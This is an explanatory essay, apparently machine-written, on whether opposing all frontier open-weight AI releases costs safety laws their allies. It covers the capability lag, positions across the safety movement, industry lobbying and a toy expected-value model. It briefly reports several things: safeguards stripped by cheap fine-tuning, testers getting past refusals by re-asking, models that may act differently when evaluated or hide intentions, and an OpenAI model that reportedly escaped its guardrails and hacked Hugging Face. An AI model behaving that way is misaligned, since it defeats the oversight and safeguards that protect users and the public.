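# Does opposing every frontier open-weight AI release cost safety legislation its allies?

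## What is blanket opposition to open-weight models, and who holds it?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released the weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss and two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT line are closed, which means the companies keep the weights and sell access to the models.

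People who want strong AI safety laws disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. Some take a position of blanket opposition, meaning they think no developer should, whatever tests of a particular model show. This position has political consequences apart from its technical merits, because open models have supporters among academics, software developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians, and a safety law may need the same people's support.

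### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can then run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input.

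The company behind a closed model keeps the model file on its own machines. Customers send requests over the internet, through an app or a program, and the company runs the model and returns the answers. Because every request passes through the company, it can screen, log or refuse requests, close accounts, or replace the model overnight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any further contact with its developer.

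Strictly, "open-source AI" means a model whose developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so that outsiders could in principle rebuild it. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" releases leave out the data or the full code. In political debate, people call all of these releases "open source", and disputes over the term are nearly always about downloadable weights.

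Releasing a model's weights is a safety problem because nobody can undo it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. A developer also cannot see how people use those copies, or cut off someone who is using one to break into a hospital's network.

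Guardrails also work poorly on open-weight models. Some are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs, and a user who runs a private copy can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, and removing them through further training, known as fine-tuning, costs little. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the model. When testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it occasionally refused, and they got past the refusals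 by asking again.

To build a model that stays safe in anyone's hands, developers can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The results so far are mixed. In some experiments, filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but a version of the method that researchers tried on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make that difficult. This matters politically because a rule that allows release only of models that resist misuse would be permissive if developers can build such models and close to a ban if they cannot.

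People who favor open weights already know all this, and much of it is why they favor them. A hospital or a law firm can run the model without sending its data to anyone. The provider cannot change or retire the model. Outsiders can examine it, including safety researchers, and AISI has a team whose work partly depends on access to weights. The two camps mostly agree about what a release does but disagree about whether it is worth doing and who gets to decide.

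### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best open and closed models affects how urgent this issue is. AISI treats the gap as the months in which defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can prepare before similar abilities circulate without safeguards.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the programmer who writes as yaroslavvb, calculates an open model's lag as the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high on a test to the open model's release. The answer depends heavily on the test. The research group Epoch AI, which collects its work on the subject under *Open-weight models*, has published several conflicting figures from different tests.

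| Source and date | What the score measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning, from photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A general index that combines many tests | 4 months, on average since January |
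| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A different general index, for GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |

So the lag is somewhere between three and seven months, and the newest estimate for hacking, which worries governments most at present, is at the longer end. Whether the gap is closing is less clear than people often suggest. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figure of four to seven is a real narrowing. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The gap has clearly narrowed since March 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, guessed it was about two years, based on a rough comparison of one open model with GPT-3.5.

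An open model can also trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb uses, matching a closed model from March. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American evaluation still found it far behind the leaders on offensive cyber tasks. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will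 repeat them.

These numbers leave the stance somewhat vague, because someone who opposes open release "at the frontier" has to decide whether a model six months behind counts. If it doesn't, there may be almost nothing to oppose at any given moment, but if it does, the stance covers most of the open models that businesses and researchers care about. An American campaign also faces the problem that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and an American statute can stop an American company from publishing weights far more easily than it can stop Z.ai.

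### From opposition to support

It is hard to find an organisation that has publicly endorsed blanket opposition. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the AI safety movement in August 2026 for Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and reported that most safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral". He knew of none that made open weights the centrepiece of its activism, and asked readers to tell him if he had missed one. Alexander is a movement insider who is also neutral and thinks a fight over open weights would waste political capital. His survey is therefore good evidence of the movement's priorities but weaker evidence of what its members privately want.

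A much more common position is conditional release, under which developers may publish weights if testing shows that the model lacks specified dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on its demonstrated safety. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thinks the sides are closer than they sound. He writes in *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* that almost everyone wants great care with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction, and that the current dispute is over how many procedural constraints to lock in now.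 He attributes that dispute to a breakdown of trust.

Conditional release includes a wide range of positions, though, and the strictest come close to blanket opposition. MIRI's is the best example. Its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to a US Commerce Department consultation, said that releasing weights is appropriate only "if one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". For misuse by criminals or terrorists, MIRI described a test that a model would pass if skilled evaluators, using every enhancement available, tried and failed to get serious help with a dangerous task. For harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative, MIRI saw no adequate test, writing that "there is currently no way to know the true limits of these capabilities". A model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently, and even a model that lacks an ability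 may acquire it later, when a stranger fine-tunes it.

Together, the condition and the science rule out releasing the weights of powerful models. MIRI drew that conclusion itself when it discussed the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, writing that if companies followed them, then for sufficiently powerful models "it will not be appropriate to make the weights widely available". In the same submission, however, MIRI said that the open models of the day probably posed no catastrophic risk, and it counted their value to outside researchers as a reason for making current models more open. Opponents could therefore call MIRI prohibitionist, and supporters could deny it, by quoting different parts of the document.

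The position of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit, is harder to determine. The paper by Casper and colleagues has 22 authors, including CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, his colleague Steven Basart, a researcher from Hugging Face and several from the UK institute. It lists sixteen unsolved technical problems and presents solving them as key to capturing the benefits of open models as well as limiting the harm. This wording suggests that its authors expect open models to exist and want them to be safer. But the paper excludes questions of governance from its scope, and it represents the views of its authors rather than their employers, so it is weak evidence about what CAIS would want from a legislature.

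Some people support open weights on safety grounds, the position furthest from blanket opposition. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that guardrails are easy to remove and that a released model has no "kill switch". He concludes that the United States should build better open models of its own. He thinks that if it withdraws, the world will run on Chinese open models whose developers take less care, and Washington will have less standing to negotiate common safety rules with Beijing. MIRI would recognize the risks he describes, but he disagrees with it about what would happen if the United States stopped releasing open models.

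### Three things that people call a ban

Critics of the safety movement often say it wants to ban open-source AI. This charge combines people who openly call for a stop to open releases, people who support policies that would stop them as a side effect, and people who deny wanting the ban that critics attribute to them.

The clearest declared demand came in September 2023, when a small group of protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco offices to object to the company releasing the weights of its Llama models, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". They opposed open release itself, though they were asking a company to change its practice rather than asking a legislature to pass a law. Holly Elmore, who organised the protest, went on to lead PauseAI US, whose main demand is an international pause on building frontier AI. Under such a pause, nobody would train the next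 frontier model, so there would be no new frontier weights to release.

PauseAI, an international volunteer movement organisationally separate from PauseAI US, goes far towards blanket opposition without mentioning weights. *A new phase for PauseAI* restates its demand for a treaty establishing "a pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The movement recently dropped the word "temporary". Its *FAQ* says it does not want to ban all AI, "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". The ten statements in its *Core Positions*, which every chapter must adopt, concern the pace of progress, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably share human values, and society's right to choose, and do not mention open weights.

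The detailed proposal would nonetheless end open frontier releases. PauseAI (2024) would halt the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. It counts a system as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, takes over 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. But Epoch scores the model at 148 on a general capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, so the capability criterion would cover it, along with nearly every other open model that people now use for serious work. PauseAI's rule for any models the pause still allows is "Only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present," which, read by itself,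 is conditional release.

MIRI has also shifted its focus from the conditions on release to training itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI staff wrote to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have governments prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and any later round of training above 10^23. By Epoch AI's estimates, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the main limit, and gpt-oss-120b almost five times, so developers could not lawfully train successors at that scale. But GPT-4, a closed model that was three years old in 2026, took about 21 times the limit. The treaty would restrict closed companies most, and its stated aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

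ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, also campaign publicly for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would bind open and closed developers equally. It does not settle what should happen to the weights of models that fall short of superintelligence, as all frontier models currently do, so calling for it does not by itself make either group a blanket opponent of open-weight models.

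A pause or a training limit treats all developers alike, but other rules single out open developers without naming them. If a law requires a company to be able to shut down every copy of its model, a closed company can comply by switching off its servers, but a company that has published its weights cannot comply. The same may be true of a licence that requires monitoring users. Such a rule is a de facto ban on open weights, whether or not its drafters noticed. Liability can have a similar effect. PauseAI would hold the creators of models liable for criminal acts that people commit with them. A closed company can limit that risk by watching its customers, while an open one bears it without seeing how its model is used. Defenders of open models have better reason to complain about these rules than about a general pause, because the rules leave their closed competitors in business.

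Some people accused of wanting a ban deny it. In July 2026, when critics accused Anthropic of seeking to outlaw open models to protect its business, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such denials do not convince everyone, for the same reason that MIRI is hard to classify. Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten. A developer who shares that expectation would see a promise to allow only harmless models as a delayed ban.

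People also retell predictions of a ban on open-weight models as demands for one. Hedlin cites AI safety experts who predict that governments will ban these models "before too long", and Alexander doubts that open weights can last but opposes any effort to end them now. A person can expect a ban without wanting one, but the two are easy to confuse in a heated argument, and those who confuse them may be sincere.

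So few people declare blanket opposition, but a developer might reasonably suspect many more of holding it. Some safety advocates claim that opposing every frontier open-weight release drives away academics, open-source developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians whose support safety laws need, and gives them a reason to organise against those laws. Others claim that a clear, uncompromising demand wins more public support than a hedged one, and keeps a law from being diluted by concessions until it does little of what its drafters intended.

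## How could opposing open weights cost a safety law its support?

When a safety law's backers oppose open weights, the law may lose supporters and gain organised opponents. Nobody can rerun a legislative session with the same bill and different backers, so the evidence has to come from participants' accounts and the public record of who opposed which law and why.

### Giving scattered opponents an enemy

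Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, set out the fullest version of the argument in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power, whatever its members intend. If a law requires approval before a model's release, for instance, someone has to decide which models pass, and Ngo expected safety advocates to end up making that decision. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a group is gathering power for good reasons, so in his view they will resist it either way.

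In the discussion below the post, Ngo applied this idea to open weights. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Ngo recalled it growing from a handful of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force, and he thought safety advocates' hostility to open source was "perhaps the single biggest driver" of the change. He argued that people form a movement much more easily when they have an enemy. He compared this with Silicon Valley's quarrel with the Democrats, in which technology executives had reasons to push back for years but had only recently organised to do so.

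His first example was e/acc flags he had seen, based on a libertarian one, with a dare to the authorities to "come and take" the movement's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. His second was libertarians he had talked to who had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier AI. He judged these libertarians too serious to fall for internet memes. The examples support his general point better than his specific one, because the flag is about limits on chips, and a libertarian can dislike a state safety bill for many reasons unrelated to open weights.

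One commenter thought the clash was coming anyway, because people who passionately want the fastest possible progress already have a strong motive to fight regulation. On this view, even if nobody had mentioned open source or written SB 1047, some group would eventually have proposed something else that accelerationists hated, and they would have organised then. Ngo replied that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for innovation could have gone in many directions. He gave the example of the politician Vivek Ramaswamy, who is strongly against regulation but had no strong views on AI. Ngo suggested that the movement might have ended up closer to Ramaswamy's position without such a convenient enemy.

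The commenter asked for more evidence that safety advocates had caused the change, calling this the biggest crux. Ngo answered that "no legible evidence jumps to mind". He was relying on impressions, as one of the few people with close social ties to both camps. Those impressions are good evidence of what accelerationists complained about in 2024, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if safety advocates had not opposed open source. Other readers objected that his employer, OpenAI, stood to gain if the safety community lost influence. That matters less for his view of open weights, since OpenAI's business depended on closed models.

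Ngo advised safety advocates to stop trying to cover everything. He wrote that, by default, a proposal should be useless in about 20 percent of the scenarios its designers worry about, or leave 20 percent of the work undone, because trying to cover the rest provokes disproportionate resistance. He thought someone who mainly fears dangerous AI built by large companies or governments should "basically ignore open-source". He made an exception for people who expect harm to come from competition among many AI systems, as Dan Hendrycks has argued. He thought they were wrong, but that opposing open source made sense given their assumptions.

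Another reader asked why Ngo equated open source with small groups of hackers, when Meta was the largest supplier of open weights and its newest Llama model rivalled the best closed ones. The objection is fair, because a law that ignored open weights in 2024 would have left out part of what one of the richest AI developers was doing.

### What Leading the Future's donors wanted

If Ngo is right, people who organised against AI safety laws should mention open weights when they explain why. The largest organisation opposing these laws is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025, a year after Ngo's post, with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’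 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the reasons the network's leaders gave at its launch, and open weights are not among them. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who run the network, warned of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and impose a patchwork of regulation. They promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China take the lead. The timing suggests that state laws were a large part of the motive. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate had killed earlier that year. The Information likewise describes the network as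 focused on combating state-level rules.

The founders could also copy the recent success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the technology industry. It led a coalition that put more than $130 million into the 2024 congressional races and won friendlier treatment for cryptocurrency, as Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms* reports. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto worked for the super PAC.

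The firm had moved into politics earlier. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced that it would back candidates for the first time. He wanted AI to obey the law without the government "regulating math, FLOPs" or research methods. (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that regulators count to measure a training run.) He gave as much of the essay to crypto and biotechnology. Seven months later, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) listed the ways they thought Washington was hurting start-ups, including AI regulation, crypto investigations, pressure on banks, blocked mergers and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Neither essay mentions open source. The two men came closest to the subject in a podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen's *Politics & the Future of Tech* (2024), which they advertised as covering "why we need decentralized AI".

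All this favours Ngo's critic, though the donors' silence about open weights is not conclusive. Donors pick the reasons that sound best in a press release, and jobs and China are easier to sell than downloadable weights. But Brockman's company makes its money mainly from closed models, and he had no obvious reason to spend tens of millions defending open ones. Andreessen and Horowitz had crypto investments and a tax bill to worry about. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* describes their politics as a defence of venture capital that is barely taxed or regulated. That would explain the donations, which would probably have come even if nobody had objected to an open release. Ngo's claim is more plausible for the developers, academics and libertarians who joined the same side without being paid to.

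Political scientists would also have expected well-funded opposition. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. The benefits of a safety law are spread over everyone, while a few companies and their investors bear most of the cost. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) tested ideas of this kind by comparing what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups wanted with what the government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. It found that business groups and the affluent had substantial influence, and that average citizens had almost none after accounting for what the other groups wanted.

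However, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, because most of the time nothing changed. Safety advocates usually want change, so gaining an organised opponent probably hurts them more than losing a supporter.

Leading the Future's results are poor for its size. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, had spent about $15 million for Bores. The industry had become cautious by the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent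 of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the networks had noticed how much the public disliked AI. Election results do not show how many legislators decided against sponsoring a bill after seeing Bores lose.

### Losing the experts whom legislators consult

Most legislators cannot judge technical claims about AI risk, so they rely on people who can. In 2024 IBM, which publishes open models, spent months lobbying Congress with its allies. Politico's *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes the effect on Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI. He said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were really dangerous, and he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said that before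 legislating he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop.

A professor with no commercial interest could have helped answer Lieu. But many of the academics best placed to do so work with open models, and they are unlikely to testify for a law if they think its backers want those models gone. Ngo has raised a related worry that blocking open source could stall research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That would hurt the researchers the safety movement most needs as witnesses.

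Obernolte and Lieu did later write legislation, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes their two bills from the summer of 2026 in *AI #179 Part 2*. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create federal duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut their models down. Lieu presented his bill as a response to a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face. Expert support may therefore matter most before anything has gone wrong, when legislators have only arguments to rely on.

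Research on lobbying gives some reason to think that having varied supporters helps. In *When Diversity Works*, Wiebke Marie Junk (2019) studied whether lobbying coalitions got what they wanted on 50 policy issues in five European countries. She expected diverse coalitions to signal broad support to politicians but to have more trouble working together. She found that they did better than coalitions of similar groups on prominent issues, but worse on obscure ones. In *Prioritized Interests*, Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) analyzed the positions that groups took on thousands of bills in the US Congress. He found that committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different sectors, while the number of supporters and their campaign donations made no clear difference.

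Neither study is an experiment, and a bill that is likely to pass anyway may attract a wider range of supporters. Neither author examined what happens when a movement drives away one particular group. Still, if Junk's result carries over to AI, safety advocates needed the open-source community less in 2023, when few voters cared about frontier AI, than in 2026.

### Making the charge of capture believable

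Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve established companies by keeping competitors out. Andreessen and Horowitz make this concern central to their politics. In *The Little Tech Agenda* they describe successful companies that "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting the government to write rules that no start-up can meet. Critics can easily apply this argument to AI safety. Open-weight models are among the main competitors of companies that sell access to closed ones, so a campaign against open releases would help those companies whatever the campaigners intended.

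The funding makes the story easier to believe. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic has given millions more to an affiliated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge. Andreessen has dismissed safety groups as "doomer astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. A safety advocate can truthfully answer that Leading the Future also gets its money from people with a stake in the outcome, including the president of a company that mainly sells closed models, but this won't do much to persuade an open-source developer who distrusts both companies.

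Mowshowitz thinks exempting open models does not make the charge go away, as it should if blanket opposition is what makes the charge believable. When someone proposes safety checks only for the companies furthest ahead, he writes, critics still accuse those companies of trying to shut out competitors, even though only those companies would pay for the checks. He says this has gone on for about four years. The first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act conceded that the bill would not kill open source, then condemned it because a regulator could later change the thresholds.

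Mowshowitz is a fierce partisan in this dispute and had not yet read the bill when he wrote. The loudest people on social media are also not a fair sample of those who might support a safety law. A legislator or a university can read a statute and see whom it burdens. But the critics' fear about the thresholds has some basis. If a movement's members have said that no frontier model should be open, a developer has reason to wonder how long an exemption will last, and reading the bill can't answer that.

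### Spending political capital

Political capital is the limited goodwill, attention and influence that a movement can use to press its demands. Scott Alexander's case for neutrality on open weights, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, is mostly about where to use it. Drawing on the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face incident, he argues that governments hate to prepare for disasters but love to react to them, often too strongly. People treat even a small precaution as tyranny before anything happens, then call any restraint weakness after the first shock. Early action therefore takes a lot of political capital, and he concludes that a movement should pursue it only where waiting for the first shock would be too late.

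He thinks AI takeover passes that test because a superintelligent system that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. There might be no small disaster to learn from, and the research needed to prevent the large one could take years. He thinks criminal hacking with open models fails the test because, after billions of dollars of damage and some lawsuits, governments would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

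Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to act as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people. He argues that fighting now, against a strong coalition that is sure it is right, would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail". He wants safety advocates to say honestly what they expect to happen and take no action. They could still support good policies that happen to damage open weights, as long as they admitted the damage.

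Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between the time AI doubles bioterrorism's effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. In that case, the first attack to warn governments would already be a catastrophe. He accepts that this could happen, but thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention in time.

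Published weights can't be recalled, so a ban passed after the first small disaster would stop only later releases. Alexander's plan therefore works best if the models already released by then can do only limited harm. That may well be true of hacking, where defenders can repair their software, but it is much less certain for biological weapons.

Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters to come first if AI improves gradually enough, but he doubts that governments will respond seriously before people get hurt or something catastrophic happens. He was struck by how few questions reporters asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the Hugging Face attack. Yet Lieu had a bill ready within weeks. Mowshowitz and Alexander can both find support in the attack, since it quickly led to proposals but not to the ban that Alexander's theory predicts after a worse one.

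The argument also depends on a fight using up a movement's influence, but some fights bring in members and money. An extreme demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable, which is a form of what sociologists call the radical flank effect. Alexander does not estimate how much influence the movement has or how much of it a campaign would use up, so "100%" is better read as a strong opinion than as a measurement.

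### Souring later proposals

Ngo expected governments, the public and even the AI companies to want regulation of the large labs within a few years, unless such proposals became toxic first. He thought that turning them into "a referendum on open-source" was one of the best ways to make them toxic. On this account, a fight over open weights in one bill mainly hurts the chances of later laws that have little to do with open weights.

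The arguments of 2026 partly support him. Mowshowitz complains that certain people still insist, falsely in his view, that SB 1047 would have banned open source, and that they treat the bill as an "Original Sin" for which they still blame safety advocates. Whether he is right hardly matters politically, because the grievance over that failed bill was still shaping how people received new ones two years later. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw the same rhetoric return even though many of the risks the bill addressed had by then appeared in the real world.

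It is harder to say whether the grievance changes anyone's position. People who already oppose regulation have good reason to keep repeating an old accusation, and they would find another without this one. The grievance would matter if someone with no settled view of AI laws first heard of safety advocates as the people who tried to ban open source, and distrusted their next bill for that reason. Ngo's libertarians may be examples, but nobody has counted such people.

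### How much support a law can afford to lose

If a law's value is its chance of passing multiplied by the amount of risk it removes if it passes, the two sides would have to agree on both quantities for each version of the law. Suppose, for illustration, that a full law that restricts open weights removes 10 units of risk, and a version that spares them removes 8 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The second version is worth 0.40 × 8 = 3.2 units, so the full law is worth more only if its chance of passing is above 3.2 ÷ 10, or 32 percent.

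The 8 here corresponds to Ngo's advice to leave a fifth of the work undone. On these numbers, the advice is good if restricting open weights would cut the chance of passage by more than 8 percentage points. But if sparing open weights ruins most of the law, so that it removes only 3 units, the weakened law is worth 0.40 × 3 = 1.2. The full law then needs only a 12 percent chance of passage to match it, so its backers would be right to insist on the restriction even if it cut the chance of passage by almost 28 percentage points.

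Two of Alexander's points change the result. First, a fight over open weights may also use up goodwill elsewhere. If that loss is worth 1 unit, the full law in the first case needs 42 percent instead of 32 to make up for it. Second, legislators may strengthen a weak law later. If, in the second case, there is an even chance that they close the gap after a first small disaster and recover all 7 missing units, the exempting version removes 6.5 units on average.

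| Illustrative case | Risk removed by the version that spares open weights | Its value at a 40% chance of passing | Chance the full law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption costs little | 8 | 3.2 | 32% |
| The exemption costs little, but the fight also wastes 1 unit of goodwill | 8 | 3.2 | 42% |
| The exemption costs a lot | 3 | 1.2 | 12% |
| The exemption costs a lot, with an even chance of a full repair later | 6.5 | 2.6 | 26% |

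Whether the version with the exemption removes 8 units or 3 depends mainly on which danger the law is meant to prevent. People who worry that the most advanced systems will escape human control expect the danger to appear first in the large closed labs, so they lose little by exempting models that are several months behind. The exemption gives up a great deal of protection against terrorism, because terrorists can use an open model without a company watching. Stricter rules for closed models might even push criminals towards open ones, which would further lower the number of units removed.

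If an American law cannot reach Chinese open models, its full version removes less risk than its backers hope, and the two versions differ less in how much risk they remove. The chance of repairing the law later depends on how much harm people can do with the weights already in circulation when legislators act.

The chances of passing are harder to estimate. The 40 percent figure is based on the assumption that an exemption wins some people over. If Mowshowitz is right that opponents fight a bill with an exemption just as hard, the two versions have about the same chance and the full law is always the better choice. The difference in their chances could be large if Ngo is right, particularly now that AI is such a prominent issue. It depends on how many academics, developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians object specifically to restrictions on open weights, and how many would oppose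 the rest of the law anyway.

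## What do academics, developers, civil-liberties groups and libertarians each object to?

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public whether the US government should restrict open weights. President Biden had ordered the inquiry in an executive order on AI the previous October. People from all four groups responded, and NTIA counted 332 written comments in total, including MIRI's. The comments are the best record of each group's formal position, because everyone was answering the same questions and most were not yet fighting over a particular bill. But they are more than two years old, and open models were far weaker then.

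Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, drafted it with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group. The signers came from all four groups and included computer scientists from Princeton and Stanford, the open-model developer EleutherAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

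The signers accepted that openness may sometimes make risks worse. They wanted the government to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. For fake images, that would mean comparing an open image generator with a closed one and with Photoshop. The signers opposed "heavy-handed" measures such as broad export controls. They also objected to judging a model's danger only by the computation used to train it, which is how MIRI's draft treaty later set its limits.

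The signers' immediate worry was the Commerce Department. They cited a December 2023 remark by Alan Estevez, who ran its export controls, that he had a team working on what to do about large language models. This alliance therefore formed at least partly in response to national-security officials, so safety advocates are not solely to blame for it.

NTIA answered in July 2024 with *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, which compares restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting certain classes of them later. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented this as support for making powerful models widely available. A supporter of conditional release could have accepted most of the advice too, so the two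 sides' stated positions were closer than their later quarrels suggest.

### Academics

Many academics need open weights for their research. Someone studying interpretability records the numbers that pass through a model as it processes a sentence, then changes some of them to see how the output changes. A customer of a closed model sees only the output. The signers of the joint letter quoted an earlier paper by Stephen Casper and others, who found that auditors with access to the weights can run stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it.

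Open weights also make results easier to check, because a downloaded model stays the same. A company can alter or retire a closed model after a researcher has published a paper about it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Running a small open model can also be much cheaper than paying for millions of requests to a closed one.

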